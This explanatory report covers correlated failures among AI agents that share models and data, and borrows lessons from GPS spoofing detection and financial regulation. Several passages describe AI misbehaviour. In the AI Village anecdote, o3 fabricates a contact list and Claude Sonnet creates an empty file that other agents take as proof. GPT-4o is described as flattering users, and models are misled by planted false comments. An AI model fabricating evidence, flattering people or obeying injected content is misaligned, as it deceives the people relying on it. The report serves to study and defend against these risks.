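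Pairs of more capable models matched more closely. Capability strongly predicted the match on both general benchmarks that the researchers tried, while having the same developer made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that two capable models from different companies are more correlated than two weak models from the same company. If so, an owner who divides agents between leading developers gets less variety than one would expect from the different brand names.

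The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Each model appears in six pairs, so the 21 pairs are not independent observations and the reported significance is probably too high. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and seven took this test, so apparently only three pairs shared a company, which is hardly enough to tell whether a shared company matters. Most of the models were also small or cheap, and the strongest was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so we can only guess whether the trend continues in the best models of late 2026.

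The measured correlation itself is substantial. When N models act together, the variance of their average residual behaviour is

(1 − ρ)·σ²/N + ρ·σ²

where σ² is the variance for a single model and ρ is now the average correlation between models. The first term shrinks as models join, but the second stays the same however many there are. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of similar models would remove only about half of the variance. The same arithmetic limits voting and averaging.

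Models also tend to make the same mistakes when answering ordinary questions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, cite a comparison of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models that chose among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Some of the excess may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which would also attract people, but shared errors are a problem for an agent's owner whatever their cause.

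### A simulated market with one false story

Ross and colleagues next built a market with one asset, whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were language models that saw a slightly noisy estimate of this value, and the rest traded at random. The more language models took part, the more closely the price followed the true value. Accurate shared information therefore stabilised the market.

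The researchers then gave every model eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When the true value rose to 120, a model that relied on the comments would estimate it at below 100 and sell an asset it should have bought. In a market made up entirely of language models, the average pricing error reached five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. The false comments cut the share of orders that moved the price in the right direction from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three.

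The false comments also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so some of the damage may come from following an instruction rather than from the false information. The experiment cannot separate the effect of a shared input from that of a shared model, because each simulated market used only one language model. The researchers also didn't give each trader a different false story, which would have shown how much of the harm came from sharing the same one. The result is good evidence that a population of similar agents can turn from helpful to harmful when its shared information is false, but it doesn't show which shared dependency to remove.

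In the *DRNOISE* test, one false summary changed most of the correct answers of all five models, which came from several companies. This suggests that switching models would probably have protected few agents that read the summary.

### Crowding and cascades

Crowding occurs when many agents seek the same limited resource at once. Suppose 10,000 household agents read a forecast that electricity will be cheapest at 2 a.m., and all of them charge a car then. The forecast was right when they read it, but their combined demand drives up the price. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical scenario, in which trading agents in an electricity grid herd together and make prices swing. Crowding can happen without false input, but someone who can falsify the forecast can choose when it happens.

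In a cascade, each agent reacts to what others have just done. The best-known example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion from the American stock market. According to regulators, a large investor's program was selling futures contracts at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the investor's program sell faster.

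Ross and colleagues attribute the crash to programs with similar rules of thumb. But the investor's program and the high-speed traders followed quite different rules. Reacting to the same market was enough to connect them. False information may also have contributed. American prosecutors later charged a trader over fake orders that they said helped cause the crash, though how much those orders mattered is disputed.

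Whether a cascade dies out depends on how many further failures each failure causes. If that number is r, and r is below 1, n initial failures lead to about n/(1 − r) in total. Ten failures become 20 if r is 0.5 and 100 if r is 0.9. If r is above 1, failures can spread through most of the population. Nagaraj and Lee derive a threshold of this kind for agents connected in a network. In their model, dividing the network into segments makes it harder for failures to spread but does not protect against a fault in an AI model that every segment uses.

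A false input can mislead agents that never read it if it starts a cascade. Suppose all 10,000 agents have orders to sell a holding if its price drops below 50, and the market price is 60. A false feed shows 2,000 of them a price of 48, and they sell. If their selling pushes the market price down to 49, the other 8,000 sell as well, although their own feeds are accurate. The Associated Press hoax probably spread partly in this way.

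Agents can also create the false input themselves. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When asked to look it up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for its contents for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. This is one anecdote, and the only harm was wasted time, but the error spread even though the group mixed models from different companies.

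### How few suppliers there are

According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud provide about 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents run on. Google supplies both models and cloud hosting, so the two dependencies overlap.

These figures are approximate. Trout and colleagues themselves say nobody systematically tracks the share of agents that rely on the same three model companies. The share that use the same tools and data sources is also untracked. These include search services, so there is no reliable figure for how many agents would see a false page that ranked highly in one search engine. This may be the most important missing number for assessing the danger of false inputs.

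Agents that run on different models may also depend on the same model through their tools. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that the share of Model Context Protocol tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, mostly because coding agents were writing them. A mistake that a popular coding model tends to make could therefore end up in tools used by agents from every company.

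The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-commissioned scientific review, said that a fault in one widely used model could disrupt sectors including finance and healthcare. It found little research on predicting or mitigating such failures. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers a narrower range of risks and has no section on the subject. Trout and colleagues estimate that at most fifty people worldwide work full time on failures that emerge from interaction between agents.

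### What an accidental outage can measure

In October 2025 a cloud infrastructure outage affected numerous financial firms in Britain, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The best-known outage that month was at Amazon Web Services, whose review traced it to an automated process that had left an empty domain name record for a database service in Virginia. Services far from Virginia stopped working because they depended, often indirectly, on that record.

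An outage like this shows roughly how many systems depend on a supplier, but it is much less useful for estimating how many would act wrongly if the supplier's data were false. An outage resembles jamming, while false data resembles spoofing. A program that receives no data usually stops, reports an error or switches to a backup, whereas one that receives plausible but false data carries on. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, describes a related problem in which an AI model gradually becomes less accurate but still answers on time, so monitoring designed to detect outages shows nothing wrong.

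Accidents also happen at arbitrary moments, whereas an attacker can wait until markets are thin or a particular group of borrowers is close to its limits. The attacker can also keep the error in the false data small enough to escape notice. An attack could therefore mislead fewer agents than an accidental outage affects and still do more harm.

### Arguments for sharing

A common supplier can repair a fault for everyone at once. Trout and colleagues note that researchers have found flaws that would have affected every application built on a given company's models, and that the companies quickly patched them. They add that developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, so old weaknesses have less time to accumulate. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that would work on almost all agents, they write, but so far these remain demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss.

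Central repair gives AI agents an advantage over satellite navigation, where an old receiver may stay in use for decades. But a supplier can also distribute a fault to everyone at once. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, found that it had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions, and reversed the change a week later. That was a fast repair, but a week is a long time for agents that make payments to run with a fault. A model supplier also cannot repair a false price feed that belongs to someone else.

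Variety among agents offers some protection too. Agents that share a model still have different instructions, tools and owners. Model companies offer several families of models that fail in different ways, and Trout and colleagues report that most application developers keep a backup with another company. Correlations may be lower among real traders than in Ross and colleagues' simulation, where the traders all started with the same cash and holdings and so reached their limits at similar moments.

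The backups help mainly with outages, though, because nothing triggers a switch when the main model answers promptly but wrongly. Variety also has a limit in Ross and colleagues' own equations, which divide an agent's residual behaviour into a part common to its model family, a part common to all agents in the same environment, and a part peculiar to the agent. Mixing model families removes the correlation that comes from the family but leaves the correlation that comes from the environment, including the effect of any false input that all the agents read.

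A large common source may also be better defended than many small ones. Suppose the single source for 10,000 agents is false only one day in 10,000, because its owner can afford a good security team. The average falls from 10 failures a day to one, but all the agents still fail together about once in 27 years. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether anyone could recover from such a day. The shared source is clearly better for calendar entries, but the answer is less obvious for payments that nobody can reverse, particularly if an attacker can influence the odds. The argument is also stronger for some suppliers than for others. Trout and colleagues say that cloud hosts have a proven record of withstanding shocks, but that model companies do not have one yet.

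Nagaraj and Lee argue for limiting reliance on any single model beforehand, because monitoring cannot remove the risk that comes from shared dependence. Where harm is irreversible, however, this result follows largely from their assumption that review cannot stop the harmful action in time. That assumption is realistic for a trade that executes in milliseconds, but not for a transfer that waits a day for approval. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave fitting their model to real deployments to others. The paper makes a good case for reducing common dependencies where actions are fast and irreversible, and a weaker one elsewhere.

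### Regulation of critical suppliers

Individual firms have little reason to reduce a dependency that mainly endangers everyone else. A firm that gives up the best model bears all the disadvantages of using a worse one, while everyone benefits from a more varied market. It also can't see how many of its competitors rely on the same supplier. Insurers could in principle charge firms for this risk, but Trout and colleagues report that they mostly exclude large failures at model suppliers or cap their payments at tens of millions of dollars.

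Rules for the firms that use AI do not fully solve this problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rules assume a firm knows and controls the risks of its tools, although suppliers hold much of that knowledge and control. It calls for regulators to cover the supply chain too. Microsoft funded the research, but this is not an obvious reason to doubt the conclusion, which would place duties on Microsoft.

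Financial regulators have gone furthest in this direction. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force since January 2025, includes oversight of critical technology suppliers. In Britain, a 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover Oracle and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Nikhil Rathi, head of the Financial Conduct Authority, said the reason is that if thousands of firms depend on one supplier, its breakdown can spread to all of them (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*).

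In November the Treasury designated five more critical third parties, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). They include Bloomberg, whose market data is literally a shared input. None of the nine firms designated so far is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, although the cloud companies also sell access to AI models. The government expects the total to remain small.

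Thomas's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* explains that regulators can now require these suppliers to test their resilience, report incidents and hand over information. But the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* states that oversight covers only the resilience of services to British financial firms and does not mean the supplier is authorised. Banks and insurers remain responsible for the risks of using these suppliers.

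How much this protects agents from false inputs depends on what regulators count as a failure. A data service that delivers wrong prices on time would pass a test that measures only downtime. Shelby proposes that firms set limits for correctness as well as interruption, and decide in advance how inaccurate an AI service may become before it counts as having failed. The same rule would make sense for a price feed, if someone has an independent way to tell that the prices are wrong.

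Some shared inputs have no supplier that a government could designate. Nobody is responsible for the accuracy of the whole web, and volunteers maintain much of the documentation that coding agents read. Similarly, Reid and colleagues point out that no single authority can set rules for every agent that uses an open registry of tools.

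## Detecting false signals, in one receiver and across many

A limit on how wrong a data feed may become is useful only if someone can tell that the feed is wrong. Navigation engineers have worked on detecting false signals for more than twenty years. Some of their methods run inside a single receiver and can warn a machine while it is still using the false signal. Others compare reports from many ships or aircraft, but so far these mostly inform people elsewhere, often after the event.

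### Tests inside one receiver

Nearly every receiver already measures signal strength. It turns its amplifier down when the incoming radio energy rises, and it records how far each satellite's signal stands above the background noise. A sudden rise in energy is suspicious, and so are signals from all the satellites growing stronger together, because genuine satellites rise and set at different times. Checking for these signs takes little more than software, but the check reacts to extra power of any kind. A jammer in a passing van can trigger it, and it may miss a false signal that is barely stronger than the real one.

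The Stanford University study *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025* (Lo, Liu and colleagues) used a cheap fixed receiver in the Polish port of Gdynia, about 90 kilometres across the bay from Kaliningrad. On 18 May 2025 the receiver's amplifier readings showed interference on two GPS frequencies, but no false position appeared. The owner could not have told from the readings alone whether this was jamming or spoofing.

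Another test examines the shape of the signal. To find a satellite, the receiver slides a stored copy of that satellite's public code along the incoming signal and measures how well the two match at each point. A clean signal gives one symmetrical peak. If a false copy arrives within about 300 metres of the genuine one, the two peaks merge into a lopsided one. The receiver can detect this only while both signals are present at similar strength, so the test works best while the false signal is taking over and may find nothing afterwards. Reflections from buildings and cranes distort the peak similarly, which causes false alarms in cities and harbours. Manufacturers have to build the test in, because most receivers do not give their owners these measurements.

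The direction of arrival is harder to imitate. Genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, whereas false ones usually come from a single transmitter. A receiver with two antennas can detect this because each signal reaches one antenna slightly before the other. The extra distance that the signal travels is

d·cos θ

where d is the spacing between the antennas and θ (theta) is the angle between the signal's path and the line joining them. If the antennas are 19 centimetres apart, about one wavelength of the main GPS signal, the extra distance is 9.5 centimetres for a satellite at 60 degrees to the line and nothing for one at right angles to it. Eight satellites should therefore give a spread of values, while eight signals from one transmitter all give the same value.

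The Cornell detector on the yacht in 2014 worked on this principle. It needs a second antenna and cabling and, on an airliner, a new safety approval. Because it relies on the false signals sharing a direction, it could miss false signals sent from several places. It also gives little information while the receiver is still tracking a mixture of true and false signals.

Motion sensors provide evidence that does not come by radio. An inertial system adds up measured accelerations and turns to estimate how far a vehicle has moved. If the satellite position jumps five kilometres and the sensors have registered no such movement, the satellite position is wrong. The difficulty is that the sensors drift. A constant error a in the measured acceleration grows into a position error of

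½·a·t²

after t seconds. For a cheap sensor with an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, this is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. The receiver has to tolerate at least that much disagreement, and a false position that drifts more slowly stays within the tolerance. Better sensors narrow the gap at a much higher price. Many vehicles also use the satellite position to correct the sensors, so a slow false drift can spoil the reference too. EASA (2026) lists errors in such combined positions among the symptoms of spoofing.

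A receiver can use its clock for a similar check. After following the clock for an hour, it can predict the clock's error fairly well, so a sudden jump in the computed time is suspicious. A slow shift, however, looks like ordinary drift. Equipment that never moves has a very easy test, because any change in its computed position must be an error. This test would miss false signals that shift only the time.

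Airliners use little of this. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026), Todd Humphreys says that the built-in GPS receivers on all aircraft now flying can use only the original civil signal, which he calls "out of date by 15 years". EASA instead asks crews to watch for symptoms such as a shifted clock or an abnormal difference between ground speed and airspeed, so pilots do the motion and clock tests themselves.

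### The check on surplus satellites

Aircraft receivers routinely check whether the signals from their satellites agree, a process called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. The receiver raises an alarm if the residual, the mismatch left over from the best fit, is too large.

The earlier one-dimensional example had two transmitters 1,000 kilometres apart. The receiver was 400 kilometres from the first, and its clock error added 0.3 kilometres to every range. Adding another transmitter 500 kilometres beyond each end gives the receiver four ranges but still only two unknowns, its position and its clock error, so two of the ranges are surplus. All figures below are in kilometres.

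| | Genuine signals | One range 500 metres too long | Complete false set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range to outer left transmitter | 900.3 | 900.3 | 910.3 |
| Range to inner left transmitter | 400.3 | 400.8 | 410.3 |
| Range to inner right transmitter | 600.3 | 600.3 | 590.3 |
| Range to outer right transmitter | 1,100.3 | 1,100.3 | 1,090.3 |
| Best-fitting position | 400 | 400.125 | 410 |
| Largest residual | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

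The single wrong range moves the computed position by 125 metres and leaves a residual of 250 metres, while the complete false set moves it by 10 kilometres and leaves no residual.

The single error leaves equal residuals on the two left-hand transmitters, so the receiver can detect that one of them is wrong but not identify which. A third transmitter on that side would let it identify the wrong one. Similarly, a satellite receiver has four unknowns, so it needs five satellites to detect one wrong range and six to identify it.

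With n satellites, an error of B metres in one range typically leaves a combined residual (the square root of the sum of the squared residuals) of about

B·√((n − 4)/n)

With eight satellites, an error of 500 metres leaves a combined residual of about 354 metres. If the ordinary noise in each range is 5 metres, genuine signals leave a combined residual of about 10 metres. A receiver that allows a false alarm in one check out of 100,000 would set its threshold at roughly 27 metres, so it would easily detect the 500-metre error.

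Engineers built this check to catch faults, such as a satellite whose clock has failed. Independent faults almost never produce errors that all agree on the same wrong position, but a spoofer designs its signals to do so. The check can even do harm when a receiver picks up both genuine and false signals. If six of its eight signals are false and consistent with one another, the two genuine ones look like the faults, and a receiver that discards outliers may discard them.

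### Missed attacks and false alarms

Each of these tests needs a threshold, and a lower threshold catches smaller errors but raises more false alarms. A receiver that checks every second makes 28,800 checks on an eight-hour flight. If one check in 100,000 gave a false alarm and the checks were independent, about one flight in four would have a false alarm. The checks are not fully independent, since an error in one second tends to persist into the next, but designers still have to set thresholds much higher than they would for a single check.

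The rarity of spoofing makes the problem worse. Suppose 1% of flights are spoofed, and a detector is right 99% of the time whether or not a flight is spoofed. Out of 10,000 flights, 100 are spoofed and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises an alarm on 1% of the other 9,900 flights, which is another 99. Half of its alarms are therefore false. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

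p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of flights spoofed, d the share of spoofed flights that the detector catches, and f its false alarm rate. If spoofing affects only one flight in 1,000, as it might on a quiet route, only 9% of the same detector's alarms are real. If it affects 30% of flights, as it might beside a war zone, 98% are real. A stricter threshold that catches 90% of spoofed flights and raises false alarms on 0.1% of the others would make about nine alarms in ten real in the original example, but it would miss ten spoofed flights instead of one.

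The 1% is realistic for the world as a whole. PNT Labs' *GNSS Spoofing Detection in Aviation using ADS-B Data* (2026), a white paper from an Australian testing group, cites an industry estimate of 1,500 spoofed flights a day in mid-2024, when airlines operated roughly 100,000 flights a day. It also cites crews' reports of false alerts and growing "spoofing fatigue". A detector that is wrong half the time would probably add to that fatigue, and a tired crew may ignore a real alarm.

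Laboratory figures for detectors are hard to apply to everyday use. Laboratory researchers know which signals are false, and they can make half of their test cases attacks. A receiver on an ordinary flight meets far fewer attacks and a greater variety of harmless disturbances. Field trials with deliberate spoofing fall in between. One was the yacht demonstration, a very small sample, in which the detector missed the subtle stage. Norway holds a larger annual exercise, Jammertest, where manufacturers can see how their equipment responds to false signals. In one test in 2026, a helicopter's receiver showed the aircraft flying into the sea, according to TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS* (2026).

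There seems to be no published detection rate for receivers in ordinary use. The rate is presumably close to zero for civil aircraft, which generally cannot detect spoofing automatically.

### What aircraft broadcasts reveal

Monitoring from outside began almost as a by-product of air traffic control. Airliners use ADS-B to broadcast their position, as determined by satellite navigation, about twice a second. The broadcasts are unencrypted, and volunteers around the world run ground stations that collect them, so anyone can use an aircraft's broadcasts as readings from a navigation sensor.

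The broadcasts include a navigation integrity category, which indicates how large an area around the reported position should contain the aircraft. On the scale EASA uses, 11 means within 7.5 metres and 0 means an uncertainty of more than 20 nautical miles. Liu, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Locating GNSS Interference Sources using ADS-B with Non-linear Least Squares*, note that this value accompanies every position message, while a related accuracy value is sent less often.

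EASA treats 7 as the boundary between good and bad values, which corresponds to an uncertainty of about 370 metres. Each day it calculates the share of aircraft in each control region that reported a bad value. An aircraft counts only if it broadcast good values for long enough earlier in the same flight, which excludes aircraft with broken equipment. Several aircraft must also have trouble in the same area. EASA then averages the daily shares over 7 and 30 days. Its seven-day list of 25 November 2026 named 43 regions, with Ankara at the top, and marked six of them for spoofing.

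The quality value is a good indicator of jamming but a poor one of spoofing. The aircraft's receiver calculates it largely from how well the satellite signals agree, so a consistent set of false signals passes the check. To detect spoofing, EASA therefore looks for physically impossible movements between two reports.

Lo and colleagues list several such signs. Airliners cruise at about 500 knots, so a report that implies a much higher speed must be wrong. An aircraft that appears to fly at 200 knots far from any airport is also suspicious, although it could be a helicopter. Another sign is many aircraft appearing at one spot at the same time. Aircraft also measure altitude by air pressure, which false signals do not affect. The difference between pressure altitude and satellite altitude normally changes slowly, so a sudden change suggests spoofing. As far as Lo and colleagues know, none of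 the public maps they discuss uses this altitude test yet.

The false tracks may also indicate the spoofer's target. In Russia, Lo and colleagues found circles and other shapes 2 to 11 kilometres across. The circles were 60 to 400 metres across in Myanmar and about 300 metres across near the India–Pakistan border. Lo and colleagues suggest that the large, fast tracks target cruise missiles or fixed-wing drones and that the small, slow ones target consumer drones. This is plausible but uncertain. Their best example is a circle at Smolensk. They give its speed as 200 kilometres an hour in one place, which is close to that of a Shahed drone, but as 200 knots in another, which is nearly twice as fast.

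A spoofing map built from airline traffic can also mislead by going blank when spoofing is most likely. Detections near the India–Pakistan border stopped between late April and early May 2025, during air combat between the two countries. Lo and colleagues think airliners were avoiding the area, so none were there to report the spoofing.

### Separating spoofing from bad data

Volunteer ground stations often have poor clocks. If a station stamps one report with the wrong time, the aircraft seems to have flown at an impossible speed, even though every position it sent was correct. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (Park, Lee and Son, 2026) presents a method to remove such errors.

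Their software first picks out reports that imply a speed above 650 metres a second, more than twice that of an airliner. It then fits a smooth curve through the same aircraft's neighbouring reports, leaving out the suspect one, and measures how far the suspect report lies from the curve and from the previous report. A mistimed report still lies on the aircraft's path, so it passes, while a false position fails both tests. The software sets the limits from each aircraft's recent reports. It then groups the remaining anomalies into events that involve at least two aircraft close together in place, height and time, and requires more anomalies where traffic is dense.

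Park and colleagues applied this to 607 million reports over Northeast Asia from December 2025 to February 2026. A notice valid from 29 December until the end of January warned pilots that GPS was unreliable or intermittently lost in South Korea's airspace.

| Period | Suspected jumps | Confirmed anomalies | Events, new method | Events, older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 4,836 | 65 | 0 | 56 |
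| During the warning | 54,309 | 3,065 | 250 | 47 |
| After the warning | 5,500 | 219 | 19 | 30 |

The older method grouped jumps without checking them against the aircraft's path, and it found slightly more events in the four weeks before the warning than in the five weeks of the warning. Most of what it detected was probably timing errors. The new method's detections match the warning period much better.

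The match does not prove that all 250 events were interference. Nobody recorded when false signals were actually present, so Park and colleagues use the warning only as a reference for the dates. The match is also less impressive than it looks, because even the unchecked count of jumps rose elevenfold during the warning. The new method's main contribution is showing which aircraft and places were involved. On 5 January, for instance, it found anomalies in six of the 14 aircraft that crossed one area near Seoul.

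More than 99% of the confirmed anomalies during the warning had quality values that met the normal standard, so a monitor that relied on those values would have missed nearly all of them. The figure covers only abrupt jumps in position, which an aircraft does not produce when it loses its position through jamming or follows a smooth false track.

Detecting a false track that looks smooth requires comparing it with an independent position. PNT Labs describes a service from the company Aireon that provides one, using receivers on 66 Iridium communications satellites. When several satellites receive the same broadcast, Aireon can calculate the aircraft's position from the differences in arrival time and frequency. It flags the aircraft if this position differs from the one in the broadcast by more than about three nautical miles.

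In July 2025, an aircraft over Myanmar reported false positions for about four minutes. The positions were more than 3,000 miles away, in airspace that Australia controls, and the satellite check flagged them. In September 2024, the check flagged two episodes near Townsville, Queensland, that lasted only 15 and 30 seconds.

In the most alarming case, in August 2024, an aircraft approaching Lima appeared to be lined up with the parallel runway, which was not in use. Both shifts happened during the final descent from about 1,300 feet. It is not clear why the check caught them, because parallel runways are seldom three nautical miles apart. The false position must also have been wrong along the approach, or Aireon must have used a tighter limit there.

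Aireon supplied the data, the white paper profiles its service, and the three cases are all ones the service caught. They show that the method can work, but not how often it misses spoofing or raises false alarms. It would normally miss a false position within three nautical miles of the true one.

### Ships' reports

Ships are harder to monitor than aircraft because minutes can pass between their AIS position reports. A gap in a ship's track may mean jamming, or that no shore station was in range. Lo and colleagues found that AIS messages that contain no position can help distinguish the two. If those messages keep arriving while the position reports stop, the radio link is working and the satellite receiver probably isn't.

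This could help explain why, over three days in January 2026, no ship reported a position from an area of roughly 25 by 50 kilometres off St Petersburg. Winkel and colleagues could not tell whether interference or poor reception was responsible.

SeaSpoofFinder, their software, discards a lot of data before it searches for ships that jump together. It removes placeholder identities, including some labelled "NATO SHIP", and positions with a coordinate of exactly zero. It also filters out jumps that run almost exactly north–south or east–west, because an error in a single coordinate produces the same pattern. That filter would have removed most of the Gulf of Mexico jumps of December 2024, which Raymaker and colleagues tentatively attributed to American military testing. This makes the Gulf of Mexico a weaker case than the others in their survey, though the jumps could still have come from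 military testing rather than coordinate errors.

Requiring two ships to agree removes independent errors, but errors that ships share can pass every filter. For example, a ship's reported position sometimes jumps back to the port it left. The software rejects the jump when it happens to one ship, as in a case at Fort Lauderdale. When it happens to several ships from the same harbour, it looks like spoofing, and Winkel and colleagues think this explains part of what they found around Amsterdam.

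### Finding the transmitter

Radio signals at these frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits their reach. A transmitter at sea level reaches an aircraft at a height of h metres out to a distance of about

4.1·√h kilometres

The radio horizon is 410 kilometres away for an airliner at 10,000 metres and 130 kilometres away for an aircraft at 1,000 metres. If aircraft at the higher altitude lose GPS and those at the lower altitude in the same place do not, the transmitter must be between 130 and 410 kilometres away. *Jammer on the Horizon* describes a method that reconstructs the edge of the affected area from aircraft reports and uses it to locate the source, even where air traffic is sparse.

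Satellites can help in three ways. Some can detect the interference directly, and RNTF's *Jamming that even satellites can hear ('deaf zones' over Europe & Asia)* (2026) points to work on this from the Technical University of Denmark. As a satellite passes over a steady transmitter, the frequency it receives falls, and the timing and steepness of the fall show where the transmitter is. Other satellites, such as Aireon's, can establish where affected aircraft really were, even though spoofed aircraft report the wrong position. Radar satellites can image the suspected area at night or through cloud to show which ships were there.

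### Nineteen minutes over the North Sea

On 9 November 2026, aircraft over the southern North Sea, the Netherlands, eastern England and north-western Germany lost GPS at almost the same moment. *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026*, an analysis by the aviation data service HEXBIRD, reports that the interference lasted from 17:08 to 17:27 UTC and counts about 80 aircraft. Militarnyi's *GPS Jamming Linked to a Russian Ship Disrupted 140 Flights* (2026), which cites the same service second-hand, gives about 140, with up to 92 affected at once. The signs indicated jamming, not spoofing. *Dozens of planes lose GPS near Schiphol in jamming attack* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that seven aircraft had navigation problems while landing at Schiphol and that controllers guided them down safely. One KLM crew reported that both of its GPS systems had failed.

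The best-known public map of GPS interference, GPSJAM's *GPS/GNSS Interference Map*, showed nothing unusual for that day, and HEXBIRD notes that it stayed green. The map shows one result per day for each area. It rates interference as low if it affected up to 2% of aircraft, medium up to 10%, and high above that.

The likely reason is that nineteen minutes is only 1.3% of a day. Suppose 600 aircraft cross one area of the map in 24 hours, evenly spaced, and each spends little time there. About eight of them cross during the interference. Even if all eight lose GPS, they are 1.3% of the day's total, which counts as low. On a map of that hour alone, they would be eight of 25 aircraft, or 32%, far above the threshold for high.

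Longer interference does appear on the daily map, which showed red over the Baltic on 22 November, as Katola (2026) reports in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*. HEXBIRD's *GPS jamming reached Stockholm on 21 and 22 November 2026 (visual brief)* covers the same episode. Yet the Swedish control region is absent from EASA's seven-day list of 25 November, probably because EASA averages over a larger area as well as a longer time. This is reasonable for showing where interference persists, which is EASA's purpose, but it makes the list a poor guide to whether interference occurred on a particular evening.

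The maps' second limit is height. A single transmitter can affect airliners hundreds of kilometres away while receivers on the ground, below its horizon, work normally. Weak interference can also cover a port without reaching the aircraft above it. GPS World's *GNSS disruption at sea level* concludes that detections at high altitude cannot reliably show conditions at sea level. Barodzka (2026), in *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping*, warns that the operators of ports and telephone networks misread the maps for this reason. Barodzka works for a company that sells ground detectors, but the geometry supports the point.

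HEXBIRD placed the source at sea level north of the Dutch island of Texel, though the analysts could not determine who sent the signals. Six Russian-flagged ships were in the area, including three in a convoy with a naval escort, and a radar satellite recorded an unidentified object near them. But the convoy was outside the most likely zone in HEXBIRD's main model, Militarnyi reports. The Dutch authorities are investigating.

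### What the operators of AI agents could copy

This monitoring network arose unplanned, because rules require aircraft to broadcast their positions and anyone can receive the broadcasts. AI agents publish nothing similar, so each operator sees only what its own agents read. If a price feed is wrong for twenty minutes, a hundred operators may each see one odd decision and dismiss it.

Operators could pool a small part of that information. An agent's software could record which source it read, when, and whether the value changed abruptly, and a shared service could look for sudden changes that several unrelated operators report at once. They would not have to reveal their trades or customers. The navigation record suggests some details of the design:

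- The service should not rely on how confident an agent says it is. GPT-5 stayed confident when it repeated the false article in the Synthetic Web test, much as spoofed aircraft keep broadcasting good quality values.
- It should compare each value with the source's own recent history, as Park and colleagues do with an aircraft's path.
- It should count by the minute as well as by the day.

EASA's reporting rules are also worth copying. Airlines need not report jamming that had no effect on safety, because ADS-B data already shows the trend, but they should report every case of spoofing. Air traffic services may cover a harmless episode in one report that gives its duration and lists the aircraft affected. For agents, the equivalent of routine jamming would be an unavailable source, and the equivalent of spoofing would be a plausible but false value, which should always be reported.

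Comparing many receivers is less effective for detecting false prices than false positions. A sudden common change in ships' positions is almost always false, because many ships cannot jump to the same airport, but many prices can fall in the same minute. A monitor that raised an alarm at every common change would go off during each genuine market shock, and because manipulation is rare, most of its alarms would be false. A better monitor would look for changes that appear only among agents that read one particular source. This would have exposed the 2020 jump in the price of DAI, which occurred on Coinbase and one other exchange. It would have been less useful after the Associated Press hoax, because share prices really did fall in response to the false report.

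Parts of this already exist for other shared inputs. Research groups and internet registries collect route announcements from many networks, which lets engineers notice a hijack that the victim cannot see from its own connection. No public service seems to do the same for what AI agents read. A company that runs thousands of agents could do it internally, and some may, but it would see only its own customers. Operators would also first need to keep the right records.

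## What digital signatures prove about an input, and what they leave open

Detectors look for signs that an input is false, while authentication lets a genuine sender prove that a message is its own, usually with a digital signature. The sender keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It computes the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. If anyone has altered the message, the check fails.

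A simpler method uses one secret key both to make and to check a short code, called a tag. The sender computes the tag from the message and the key, and the recipient repeats the calculation and compares the results. Tags are much shorter than signatures, but anyone who can check a tag can also make one. If every satellite receiver held such a key, the owner of any receiver "could simply impersonate the whole satellite system", according to *Galileo's Proposed Authentication Algorithm*.

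### How Galileo authenticates its messages

Galileo's service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), combines the two methods because it has very little room. A satellite can send 600 bits of authentication data every 30 seconds, and a single ordinary signature of 512 bits would fill most of that. Galileo therefore uses tags of 40 bits and reveals each key only after using it. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) set out the procedure, which in simplified form is:

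1. The satellite broadcasts its navigation data, including its orbit and clock corrections, and a tag made with a key that only Galileo knows. The receiver stores both.
2. About half a minute later, the satellite broadcasts the key.
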